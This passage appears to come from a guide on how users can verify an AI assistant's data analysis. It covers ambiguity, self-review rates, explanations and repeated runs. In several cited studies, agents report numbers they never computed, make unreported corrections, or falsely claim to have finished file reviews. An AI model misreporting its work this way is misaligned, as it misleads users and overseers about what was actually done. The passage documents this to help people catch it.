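The same line of code can belong in different rows, depending on what the user typed. If Alex had asked "How many different products were returned?", code that adds up `quantity` would contradict the question, and a careful reader, including a model, could catch the error without opening the file. A model can't find the same error if the prompt leaves out the definition.

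### Why the prompt cannot settle what "items" means

Suppose a warehouse manager at the same company uploads the same file and types the same question, because she needs to know how much shelf space the returned goods will take. For her, 5 is the correct answer. The model receives the same words and data in both conversations, so it has no basis for approving 5 in one and rejecting it in the other. It will mislead Alex if it approves 5, and the manager if it changes 5 to 2. More careful reasoning doesn't solve this problem. The model can guess which meaning is more common, or it can say that the answer depends on the meaning.

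The argument applies only when nothing else in the conversation shows what Alex wanted. A note in the file might define "items", or Alex might have mentioned earlier that the company was worried about product quality. A good reviewer could use either clue to work out that he wanted products.

Some evidence suggests that models judge queries better when someone supplies missing facts like these. BIRD, a widely used benchmark for text-to-SQL (turning a question in ordinary language into a database query), provides short notes with many of its questions. One question asks how many patients have an abnormal level of a blood protein. Its note gives the normal range and an instruction to count distinct patients, which is the kind of instruction Alex left out.

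In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write queries for 800 BIRD questions and then, in separate requests, judge whether each query was correct. He measured the judgments by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct query gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. With only the question and the query, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.692. Adding a description of the database's tables and columns barely changed the score (0.688), but adding the notes as well raised it to 0.724. This small gain is an average over all kinds of error, including many unrelated to the notes.

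### Whether a reviewer would notice the ambiguity and ask

A good reviewer could catch the ambiguity without knowing what Alex meant, by noticing that "items" has two meanings and asking which one he wants. A human analyst might well do this. *ConDABench* (2025), a benchmark of conversations about data analysis, compares analysts with language models using the question "What is the growth rate?" An analyst would probably ask whether the user meant revenue or customers, and over what period, while a language model tends to choose an interpretation without saying so.

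*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models notice such problems. The researchers took 1,800 questions from two text-to-SQL benchmarks and made a flawed version of each, usually by having GPT-5.1 rewrite the question. The flawed versions were ambiguous, contradicted themselves, or asked for something the database did not contain. Sixteen models received both versions under three sets of instructions. The first told them only to write a query. The second added that the question might contain errors and that they must assess it first. The third told them that the question was flawed, which was false for the originals.

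| Instruction | Noticed the flaw in a flawed question | Wrote a query for the original question | Judged the original question valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a query | 32% | 99% | not asked |
| The question may contain errors | 67% | 90% | 83% |
| The question is flawed | 93% | 52% | 32% |

Without a warning, the models noticed about a third of the flaws on average, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, noticed 49%. The mild warning doubled the average, but the gain varied widely by type of flaw. With that warning, models noticed 97% of questions that contradicted themselves and 92% of those that conflicted with the database, but only 24% of ambiguous questions and 19% of those with unclear intent, the types closest to Alex's.

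The same warning also led the models to withhold approval from 17% of the original questions, so an objection under this instruction is only weak evidence that a question is ambiguous. Telling the models outright that the question was flawed did not solve the problem, because they then rejected most of the good questions too. Qwen3.5-397B accepted only 0.5% of them.

When models missed a flaw, they usually made an unsupported assumption, which Lin and colleagues found in 73% of a sample of 8,000 failures. In one example, a user asks about the "person with id 5" and the model assumes, without saying so, that "person" means an actor. The assistant made the same kind of assumption when it took "items" to mean units.

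Without a warning, newer models noticed more of the flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed 28% and Opus 5.5 noticed 49%, while GPT-5.4 noticed 26% and GPT-6.1-Sol noticed 42%. But the models in this test assessed each question before answering it. A model reviewing a finished analysis also sees an answer that assumes one meaning, which could make the other meaning harder to notice. The flaws were also constructed for the test, so flaws in real users' questions may be easier or harder to spot.

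A model that notices an ambiguity may not mention it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 general knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%, but they also labeled many clear questions ambiguous. When asked to answer the questions, even the models most likely to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

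Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages made the questions seem answerable. An uploaded data file might have the same effect, but they did not test that.

Alex would therefore probably learn more by asking "Could my question mean more than one thing?" than by asking "Is this right?" He would probably get some irrelevant answers, and a "no" would not prove that his question is clear. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models looked for flaws in data analysis tasks that experts had already corrected. Together they identified 20 of the 24 known problems exactly and 3 in part. All five missed the remaining one, an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio". One case proves little, but Alex's question has the same kind of problem.

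### How well models review queries and analysis code

Models do much better when the question is clear and the error is in the code. Liu and colleagues collected 2,018 queries that several text-to-SQL systems had written for questions in the BIRD benchmark, 1,019 of them correct and 999 wrong. Two PhD students first checked the benchmark for faulty reference queries and ambiguous questions, so the test largely leaves out errors like Alex's. Six models then judged whether each query matched its question.

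| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of all-clears that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 39% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 32% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 33% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 14% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85% | 35% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 38% | 17% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both judged 76.8% of the queries correctly. GPT-4o caught more of the wrong queries than Gemini did, but it also flagged more than twice as many correct ones. A user who wants to miss as few errors as possible would prefer GPT-4o, while someone with little time to investigate warnings might prefer Gemini. These models are now old, and they were mostly judging queries that other systems had written, so the rates don't show how well a current assistant would review its own work.

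Models also raise false alarms when they review non-database code. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests models on chip-design code, reports that they rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that more detailed review prompts can make models find faults in correct programs. A more detailed request for a check may therefore produce more warnings without making them more reliable.

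Liu and colleagues also asked the models to name the type of error in each wrong query. The models did best with errors that conflict with explicit wording in the question. They identified a wrong sort order in 58% to 83% of cases. They identified a missing condition in 36% to 71% of cases when it was explicit in the question, and in 0% to 14% when it was only implied.

The models almost never identified errors involving `DISTINCT`, the command that removes duplicates. The best model did so in 7% of cases, and three models never did. An example of this error is counting returned orders when the user asked how many different products were returned. These figures may understate how often the models noticed an error, because a model could flag a query as wrong but name the wrong type of error.

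A checklist could direct a model's attention to this kind of mistake. The review prompt in *PV-SQL* (2026), a system that writes and checks database queries, includes an instruction to verify the choice between `COUNT` and `COUNT(DISTINCT)`. With Alex's prompt, that instruction would point the model to the right part of the code, but the model would still have to guess which count he wanted.

Richardson also tested a request much closer to "check your work". He gave GPT-4o-mini each of its queries again and asked it to review the query, revise it if necessary and say how confident it was. The share of correct queries rose from 45.1% to 46.8%. The model reported at least 90% confidence in 99% of the revised queries, although more than half were wrong. Whether the original query ran and returned rows was no better than chance at separating right queries from wrong ones (AUROC 0.5).

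Tests of debugging in data science can be misleading about how models handle silent errors. In *Why Stop at One Error?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in data science programs or collected ones a weaker model had made, then asked other models to find the line responsible. GPT-4o found it in 39% of programs with one error, and found the correct set in 20% of programs with several. Programs that used pandas, a Python library many assistants use to work with tables, were among the hardest to debug.

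But Yang and colleagues kept only errors that made the program crash. The code behind Alex's 5 runs without crashing, so they would have excluded an error like his. The models also had to find the errors by reading the code, whereas an assistant that can run code would get an error message for each crash.

### Models reviewing their own migrated code

*Articulate but Wrong* (Reddy, Lolla and Sanku, 2026) tested 11 models on silent errors in their own code. The models were asked to convert short programs from Python 2, an old version of the language, to Python 3 without changing what the programs do. Some commands give different results in the two versions. For example, dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3. A converted program can therefore run without crashing but return a different number.

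The researchers chose 20 programs with traps like this and had each model convert each program under three differently worded instructions, for a total of 660 conversions. In 262 of them, the new program behaved differently from the old one. The researchers then showed each conversion and its original program to the model that had written the conversion, and asked whether the two behaved the same. The models correctly said no for 179 of the 262, or about 68%, and approved the other 83.

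Models varied widely around that average. Six of the 11 caught every change they had made. Three others accounted for 70 of the 83 mistaken approvals, and one of these approved all 25 of its own changes. The other eight models together missed only 13 of 180 changes, or about 7%. An average detection rate is a poor guide to any particular assistant. How often a model introduced changes also did not predict how well it caught them, and the model that changed the most programs caught all of its changes.

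Catching every change is impressive only if the model also approves unchanged programs. Some of the mistaken approvals may matter little in practice, because the researchers counted a program as changed if it returned 2.0 instead of 2. Without that rule, they would have counted about a third fewer changes.

A model can explain code sensibly and still draw the wrong conclusion about it. One model correctly explained that division works differently in Python 2 and Python 3, but then concluded that two programs would behave the same way because they used the same division symbol. A reader who checked only the first part of that explanation might be reassured.

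This task was relatively easy for a reviewer because the old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and each program was at most ten lines long. The model also reviewed the code in a separate request that didn't say the model had written it. Telling a model that the code is its own can make mistakes harder for it to catch. Alex's assistant has no earlier program that counts returned products, so it has much less information to start its review with.

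### Agents that test their own work

An assistant that can run commands can test its work and use the results as outside evidence, rather than rely on reading. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. One agent had to complete a mathematical proof in a language that a computer can check. It wrote a proof, ran the checking program, got an error message, fixed the mistake and ran the program again.

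The agents attempted 89 tasks three times each. For each attempt, Luo and colleagues found the moment when the agent first had a complete solution, recreated the computer's state at that point and graded the solution with the task's official tests. They compared that grade with what the agent's own checks had found. The table gives the results as percentages for four of the agents, along with the average for all ten.

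| | First solution right | Errors detected | Right solutions passed | All-clears that were right | Detected errors repaired | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 69.8 | 92.6 | 29.8 | 23.7 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6 | 48.9 | 91.5 | 55.8 | 67.9 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 91.5 | 64.2 | 75.5 | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 57.8 | 89.8 | 67.3 | 71.2 | 77.5 |
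| Average of ten | 31.9 | 61.4 | 90.3 | 51.5 | 49.4 | 57.3 |

The agents checked their work in 99.5% of the attempts that produced a complete solution, although the basic instructions did not tell them to. When they reported an error, there was one about 93% of the time. But they missed about 39% of the wrong solutions, and when they reported no error, the solution was correct only 51.5% of the time. They repaired only about half of the errors they detected.

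Checking still raised the share of correct solutions from 32% at the first attempt to 57% at the end, a far larger gain than GPT-4o-mini got from reviewing its own database queries. The tasks and models were very different, but the chance to run tests and respond to the results probably explains much of the gap. Unlike Alex's question, these tasks also came with instructions on what a correct solution had to do.

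A check can also pass for trivial reasons. Luo and colleagues counted any test of a task requirement as a check, even one that only confirmed that a file existed. For Alex, the equivalent would be the assistant confirming only that its code ran and produced a number. Three language models labeled when each solution was complete and what the checks had found. On 20 attempts that people also reviewed, the models' labels matched the human ones 77% to 87% of the time, so the study's exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

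GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 detected a smaller share of their errors than Qwen3.5-9B did, perhaps because stronger models' remaining mistakes are harder to find. Their all-clears were still more than twice as likely to be right, because far more of their solutions were correct before the check. The reliability of an all-clear therefore depends on how often the model is right as well as how well it checks.

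### What an all-clear is worth

A short calculation combines these two things. Let p be the share of analyses that are right before the check, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. An analysis can get an all-clear in two ways. It can be wrong and slip through, which happens to a share (1 − p)(1 − d) of all analyses, or it can be right and pass, which happens to a share p(1 − f). The chance that an analysis with an all-clear is wrong is the first share divided by the sum of both:

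(1 − p)(1 − d) / [(1 − p)(1 − d) + p(1 − f)]

For Claude Opus 4.8 in the test of terminal agents, p was 0.49, d was 0.58 and f was about 0.10. The formula gives a 33% chance of error after an all-clear, which matches the test result that 67% of the model's all-clears were right.

Nobody has measured all three numbers for ordinary users who ask an assistant to check a data analysis, so any figures for Alex are illustrative. Suppose p is 0.73, close to the 72% accuracy that Lin and colleagues found when models wrote queries for the original questions, and f is 0.10, as it was for the terminal agents. If the check catches errors as often as the models reviewing migrated code did (d = 0.68), an all-clear lowers the risk of error from 27% to about 12%. If it catches them about as often as models noticed unclear questions (d = 0.20), the risk falls only to about 25%.

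The table repeats the calculation for other starting risks, again with a false alarm rate of 10%.

| Risk of error before the check | After an all-clear, d = 0.68 | After an all-clear, d = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26% | 47% |
| 27% | 12% | 25% |
| 10% | 4% | 9% |

A check that catches 20% of errors leaves the user with almost the same risk as before. To lower the risk from 27% to 5%, a check with the same false alarm rate would have to catch about 87% of errors.

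False alarms make a warning much less reliable but barely change the reliability of an all-clear. With p at 0.73 and d at 0.68, raising f from 0.10 to 0.30 lowers the chance that a warning is right from about 72% to 46%, while the risk after an all-clear rises only from about 12% to 14%. A user whose assistant often flags correct work as wrong should investigate a warning before accepting the change it suggests.

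A single detection rate also hides the fact that models catch some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose that 27 of 100 analyses are wrong, 9 because they misread what the user meant and 18 because of mistakes in the code. If the check catches 20% of the misreadings and 68% of the code mistakes, it will miss about 7 misreadings and 6 code mistakes. Misreadings will have gone from a third of the errors to more than half of those that remain. If the check finds nothing wrong, Alex would therefore do better to reconsider what the question meant than to reread the code.

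A second check that finds no errors also lowers the risk by less than the first. Under the formula, it could lower the risk by as much only if the two checks missed errors independently, but a model that overlooks a mistake once is likely to overlook it again for the same reason.

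## Asking the assistant to explain its analysis

If the assistant only says that it found no errors, Alex may learn little, as the calculation above shows. If it explains its analysis, he can compare the explanation with what the company wanted to know, but the explanation has to be accurate and specific enough to reveal the error.

### What "explain this" can produce

A reply to "explain your analysis" may restate the code, give a reason for it, or list the assumptions behind it. Many replies do all three, and Alex can check each against something different.

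| What the user gets | Example | What Alex can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| A restatement of the code | "The code kept the November returns and added up `quantity`." | The code that ran |
| A reason composed afterwards | "I used `quantity` because one order can contain several items." | Nothing on record |
| A list of assumptions | "I took 'items' to mean units, not different products." | What the company wants to know |

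An explanation that reuses an ambiguous word from the question can't show that the assistant misread it. If the assistant says "I counted the returned items", Alex will read "items" as products, a warehouse manager will read it as units, and both will think the assistant understood them. "I summed the quantity of returned orders" describes the same code, but it exposes the error to a reader who wanted distinct products because it names the column and the operation.

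The sensible-sounding reason in the table is weak evidence that the choice was right, because the model could have written an equally sensible one if the code had counted distinct values of `sku`. The list of assumptions is the most useful to Alex because it gives both the meaning the code used and the one it left out.

### What analysts caught and missed

In their user study, Gu and colleagues looked at how people use explanations that come with an answer. The 22 analysts worked at one large software company, and each checked one to four of ten prepared analyses, eight of which contained errors. They could see the assistant's explanation, its code, the data at each step and a description of what the analysis was for. In 41 of 52 attempts, they started with the assistant's account of its procedure, often with the data tables open beside it. When they noticed a possible problem, they frequently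 turned to the data to confirm it.

Some errors were visible in the explanation alone. Two analysts could tell from it that the assistant had filtered flight data in the wrong order. Another noticed from the explanation that a list of top Bollywood films included *Jurassic World*. An analyst with no Python experience worked out how they would have answered a question in SQL, a database language, and compared those steps with the explanation and the code comments.

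Four analysts checked the returned-items analysis, the source of Alex's example. Two noticed a problem. A third looked through the original data but used the assistant's explanation and code to work out what the result should be, then accepted the result because it matched. This analyst had checked the assistant's work against the assistant's own method, like adding 3 and 2 again. The fourth reached a verdict without noticing any problem that the researchers recorded. Unlike the assistant, all four had the purpose of the analysis on screen.

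Explanations seemed to work better when they stated assumptions. In a task about hotel rankings, the assistant wrote that it was assuming a column called "2021" held each hotel's rank in 2021, but the column was a flag. Five of the six analysts on this task noticed an issue. Gu and colleagues also observed that, across tasks, people often found errors faster when the assistant had stated its assumptions, but they did not control for this, and the tasks differed in other ways.

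The study does not test asking for an explanation, because the analysts could not send follow-up prompts, for example to ask what "items" meant. They had also just completed a practice task with a deliberate error and knew their job was to look for mistakes, so they were probably more careful than people who receive an explanation in the middle of a working day.

### Explanations that do not match the computation

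The explanations so far have described the code correctly, but sometimes they don't. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who asks which region had the highest average revenue per active customer, excluding trial accounts. The assistant could write in its rationale that it excluded trial accounts when its query includes them. A reader who checks only the rationale would see that it matches the question and miss the error.

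This example is hypothetical, but Dutta and Moharir measured a similar gap. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 100 questions from the BIRD benchmark and, in one condition, had it summarize its intended operations before writing each query. Of the 100 queries, 83 ran, but the answer was consistent with both the query and the summary in only 67 cases. These summaries were plans rather than explanations given afterwards, but a model can evidently describe one computation and write another in the same reply.

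Sometimes the assistant never computed the number it reports. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which diagnoses errors by AI research agents, describes an agent running on GPT-5 mini that cut half the connections from a small neural network and reported the network's energy use as about 596 picojoules. The results file gave 1,191.4 both before and after the cut. The agent had assumed that the missing connections would save energy, so it halved the figure in its prose without running any code to calculate it.

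An explanation can also leave out something the code did. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026), the written instructions numbered the signal files 1 to 100, but the files on disk were numbered 0 to 99. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, corrected this and two other mismatches without reporting them. The researchers may well have wanted these corrections. But a user can't judge a correction they don't know about, and another unreported correction might drop rows they needed.

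An assistant's claims about how much work it did are especially unreliable. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, all small enough for the models to read in full. They compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had read no distinctive line from at least one file. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the user in one of these ways ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

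Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. The tasks involved documents and code, not tables of data, so the percentages may not apply to data analysis. But if an assistant tells Alex that it went through all the November orders, he should still check that claim against the record.

An assistant reveals more when asked specific questions than it does in a general report. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, followed agents through 37 programming tasks and wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened, including failed attempts, decisions and risks. When asked directly, the agents answered 93.6% correctly. Another model answered 52.0% correctly when it could read only the agents' reports to the user, and 92.7% when it had the full record. Most of the information missing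 from the reports was therefore in the record.

Reports often mentioned events without enough detail to be useful. One report referred to a test of a database program but omitted which two scripts were involved and what each one did. When Xu and colleagues added bare mentions of events to reports, readers did not answer more questions correctly. Adding the supporting details raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points over the bare mentions, although the researchers knew the correct answers when they chose those details.

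This result favors asking an assistant about particular steps over asking for a summary. But the researchers wrote their questions from the full record, so they knew what to ask about. Alex would not think to ask whether the assistant had renumbered a file, so he needs a request that covers every step, including those he does not suspect.

### Whether a stated reason is the real one

Alex can compare a restatement with the code, but he has no record of the model's reasons to compare an explanation with. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether models' explanations of themselves are faithful. A model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to information about how that process worked, so the explanation may only be a plausible account of why someone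 would give such an answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the opposite case by testing whether explanations help to predict what a model will do next. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model then predicts how the first will judge a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation reveals what the first model relied on, the prediction should improve. The researchers express the improvement as a share of the largest possible one:

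(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 84%, they provide 4 of the 20 possible points of improvement, or 20%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the figure ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own workings that outside observers lack.

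Even so, the explanations achieved less than half of the possible improvement, and 5% to 15% of them misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

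How well an explanation is written is a poor guide to how faithfully it describes what led to the model's answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to show which changes to a text would change their answer. Larger models did this more faithfully, but one kind of prompt produced explanations that were closer to those people give and less faithful. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), a very small study of three exam answers, asked six models to match the answers to their writers and then revealed who had written them. The model that had been the least accurate and most confident blamed its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations.

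Alex doesn't need to settle this debate. Even if the assistant's reason is entirely faithful, and it did choose `quantity` because an order can contain several items, the answer is still 5 and he wanted 2. He needs to know what the code computed and which meaning it assumed, and he can check both without knowing why the model made its choice.

### Missing steps are the hardest flaw to notice

If an explanation leaves out the assumption about "items", Alex has to notice the omission. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how well people and models notice this and other flaws. They took step-by-step explanations of moral judgments about pictured situations and either removed a necessary step, made the explanation contradict itself, or added an invented detail. Each of 800 people then read one explanation, either flawed or intact, and said whether it contained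 an error.

| Explanation | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

People who missed a flaw in an explanation trusted the model about as much as people who read an explanation without one (3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale), while those who found a flaw rated their trust at 1.99. A confident tone made flaws harder to find. People reported errors in 40.5% of explanations with words like "definitely" and in 50.4% of those with words like "perhaps", but they trusted the two about equally.

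The verdict also affected how people judged the reasoning. When the model's verdict agreed with the benchmark's, 31% noticed a missing step, compared with 48% when it disagreed. When the explanation was intact, 4% reported an error that was not there if the verdicts agreed, and 27% did if they disagreed. Readers seem to look harder for flaws when they dislike the conclusion. An answer of 5 returned items looks ordinary, so Alex has little reason to look closely.

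Another model asked to inspect the explanation can still miss omitted steps. The six models that Park and colleagues tested found between 30% and 68% of missing steps, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of invented details. When the researchers repeated the check five times on a smaller set, the five runs together found only 42% of the missing steps.

The wording of the request changed these results considerably. The researchers compared a general question about errors, a prompt that defined the three kinds of flaw, and a prompt that also told the model to look for a missing premise.

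| Request | Missing steps found | Contradictions found | Invented details found | False alarms on intact explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an error? | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| Definitions of the three flaws | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Look for a missing premise | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

The definitions more than doubled the detection of missing steps without adding false alarms. With the most pointed request, the reviewer found a few more missing steps but also objected to half of the intact explanations, since a reviewer told exactly what to find will often report finding it. Under that request, explanations with a missing step were only 1.8 times as likely to get a warning as intact ones, compared with about four times as likely with the definitions alone.

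Moral judgments are very different from data analysis, where a reader can check the code for missing steps. The flaws were also planted. But an unstated choice between units and products is the same kind of missing step, and Alex could find it only by comparing the explanation with something else.

### Explanations make wrong answers more convincing

Asking for an explanation can leave users worse off if they don't check the explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI model. Some answers were wrong, and some came with a paragraph of explanation. The table shows the results for answers without links to sources.

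| | Right answer alone | Right answer explained | Wrong answer alone | Wrong answer explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Confidence in own final answer (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 4.92 | 5.47 |
| Rating of the justification (1 to 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.81 | 5.51 |
| Would ask a follow-up question | 71.4% | 28.2% | 65.3% | 27.6% |

People rated explanations of wrong answers as highly as explanations of right ones, so the explanations did not help them tell the two apart. The explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Agreement rose more for right answers, so people would do better on average with explanations from a model that is usually right, but they would be less likely to catch its mistakes.

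The drop in follow-up questions may matter most for data analysis. About 65% of people would have asked a follow-up question about a wrong answer if it came without an explanation, compared with about 28% if it came with one. Alex is most likely to find his error by asking what "items" meant, but a neat paragraph of explanation above the 5 makes that question seem unnecessary.

Explanations with a visible contradiction helped people reject wrong answers. One answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so this comparison rests on few examples. But it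 suggests that specific numbers in an explanation make it easier for readers to notice an inconsistency.

In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) report an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. People who checked an AI agent's answers through its explanations reported less trust and reliance than people who checked its sources. This result is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding, though it appears to contradict it, because the studies made different comparisons. Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without explanations, whether or not anyone examined the explanations, while Asisof and colleagues compared two groups of people who were both checking the answers.

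### A request that makes the explanation checkable

These findings favor a request that is specific, covers every step and separates what the code did from what the model assumed. For example, Alex could write:

> List every step the code performed, one sentence per step. In each sentence, name the column, the filter or calculation, the unit of the result, and the number of rows before and after. Have the code print the row counts. Then list each word in my question that you had to interpret, and the meaning you chose.

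Suppose his file has 40 orders, 12 of them from November. A useful reply would contain the sentences on the left, and he could look for the matching code on the right.

| Sentence in the explanation | What to find in the code that ran |
|---|---|
| Kept rows with `order_date` in November: 40 rows before, 12 after | A filter on `order_date` that covers the whole month and no other |
| Kept rows with `order_status` "Returned to Seller": 12 rows before, 2 after | A filter with exactly that text |
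| Added up `quantity` in the 2 remaining rows: 5 units | A sum of `quantity` |

The last sentence shows the error in two ways. The unit is wrong, since Alex wanted products. The result is also larger than the number of rows it came from, and two orders for one product each can't contain five different products. A reply that said only "I filtered for November returns and counted the items" would reveal neither problem.

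Alex should check the explanation for steps that have no matching code, like the exclusion of trial accounts, and the code for steps that the explanation left out, like the renumbered files. He should use the code that the platform shows as having run, because an assistant can also write a new version that looks right but never ran. The row counts should come from the code that ran too. They are simple outside evidence, and tests on the data can provide more.

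Dutta and Moharir propose a stricter version for companies, which they call an execution contract. Before writing the query, the model fills in a form that names the tables, filters, grouping and measure, including what it will divide by what. Software can then compare the form with the query. In their test, the form did little to improve accuracy, which was 24% with it and 20% without, and the automatic checker still found queries that did not match their forms. The benefit is that a person or program can find these mismatches.

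None of these studies tested the whole request above. The answer takes more effort to read than a summary, but it doesn't require much programming knowledge. Of the 22 analysts Gu and colleagues watched, 13 said they were at most somewhat comfortable with code, and several got by with key words, comments and their knowledge of other tools. Alex can find the word `sum` next to `quantity` without knowing Python.

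## Running the same question again and comparing the answers

Instead of checking an explanation against the code, Alex could ask his question several more times and count how often he gets 5. This takes no knowledge of code, and he doesn't have to rely on the assistant's opinion of its own answer.

### From five runs to one number

Repeated runs can give different answers because a language model picks each piece of text partly at random. Researchers call each run a sample. Every run should start in a new conversation with the same file and question, because the model may repeat its earlier answer if that answer is in the conversation.

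Comparing the runs' results is a more reliable way to decide which runs agree than comparing their code, because the same calculation can be written in many ways. In *Query and Conquer*, Borchmann and Wydmuch (2025) give the example of a query that lists the department numbers in a table of employees. One version removes duplicates with `DISTINCT` and another with `GROUP BY`, but both return the same list. Borchmann and Wydmuch therefore execute every query and compare the results.

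Suppose Alex runs his question five times on the two returned orders from the start:

| Run | What the code does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the answer shown) | Adds up `quantity` | 5 |
| 2 | Adds up `quantity` | 5 |
| 3 | Counts different values of `sku` | 2 |
| 4 | Adds up `quantity` | 5 |
| 5 | Counts returned orders | 2 |

Three of the five results match the answer he saw first, counting that answer itself, so agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, write the formula as

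A = (1/K) × Σ 1[Rₖ ≃ R₀], summed over k = 0, …, K − 1

Here K is the number of runs, R₀ is the result shown to the user and Rₖ is the result of run k. The bracket is 1 if the two results match and 0 otherwise. If the answer doesn't come from a successful query, A is 0. Otherwise, with five runs, A is at least 0.2, because the shown result matches itself. Venkat and Anjali allow a match to have extra columns, and they round numbers to four decimal places. Someone comparing chat replies by eye needs similar rules, such as counting 0.83 and 83% as the same answer.

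The same runs can also be used to choose an answer. Majority voting, which researchers call self-consistency, returns the result that came up most often. It relies on the idea, summarized in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), that different lines of reasoning lead to the same right answer while mistakes lead to different ones. In a typical version for databases, *ReToolSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) has a model write 16 queries, run them, discard any that fail or return nothing, group the rest by result and return a query from the largest group.

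Agreement and the size of the largest group can be very different. If Alex's first run gives 5 and the next four give 2, the largest group holds 80% of the runs, but agreement with his first answer is only 20%.

In the table above, a vote would return 5. The two runs that gave 2 also used different methods, and only one of them counts products. Comparing only the results hides this difference, and different queries often return the same result on small databases. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, studied Spider, a text-to-SQL benchmark with easier questions than BIRD. They found 688 pairs of different questions whose reference queries return identical results on the databases supplied. Fewer than 1% of those pairs still returned identical results on a larger set of test databases.

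### Errors that scatter and errors that repeat

Repeated runs reveal less when the model makes the same mistake each time. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that on 10% of questions, every run misreads the question in the same way and returns the same wrong answer. On the other 90%, each run is right 90% of the time, the runs are independent, and no two wrong answers match.

A single answer is then wrong with probability 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19. All five runs agree on the 10% of questions that they misread, and also on 0.90 × 0.9⁵, or about 53%, where all five are right. Among unanimous answers, the share that is wrong is therefore

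0.10 / (0.10 + 0.53) ≈ 0.16

Getting the same answer five times lowered the risk of error only from 19% to 16%. The table shows what would happen with 10,000 questions.

| Runs that match the answer shown, counting itself | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,314 | 1,000 |
| 2 to 4 | 2,785 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 900 |

Comparing the runs catches all 900 scattered mistakes but none of the 1,000 misreadings, so its overall AUROC is about 0.65. In this example, an answer shared by four of the five runs is more likely to be correct than one shared by all five. Real mistakes don't divide so neatly, since wrong answers sometimes match by accident, but all five runs can still agree on a wrong answer.

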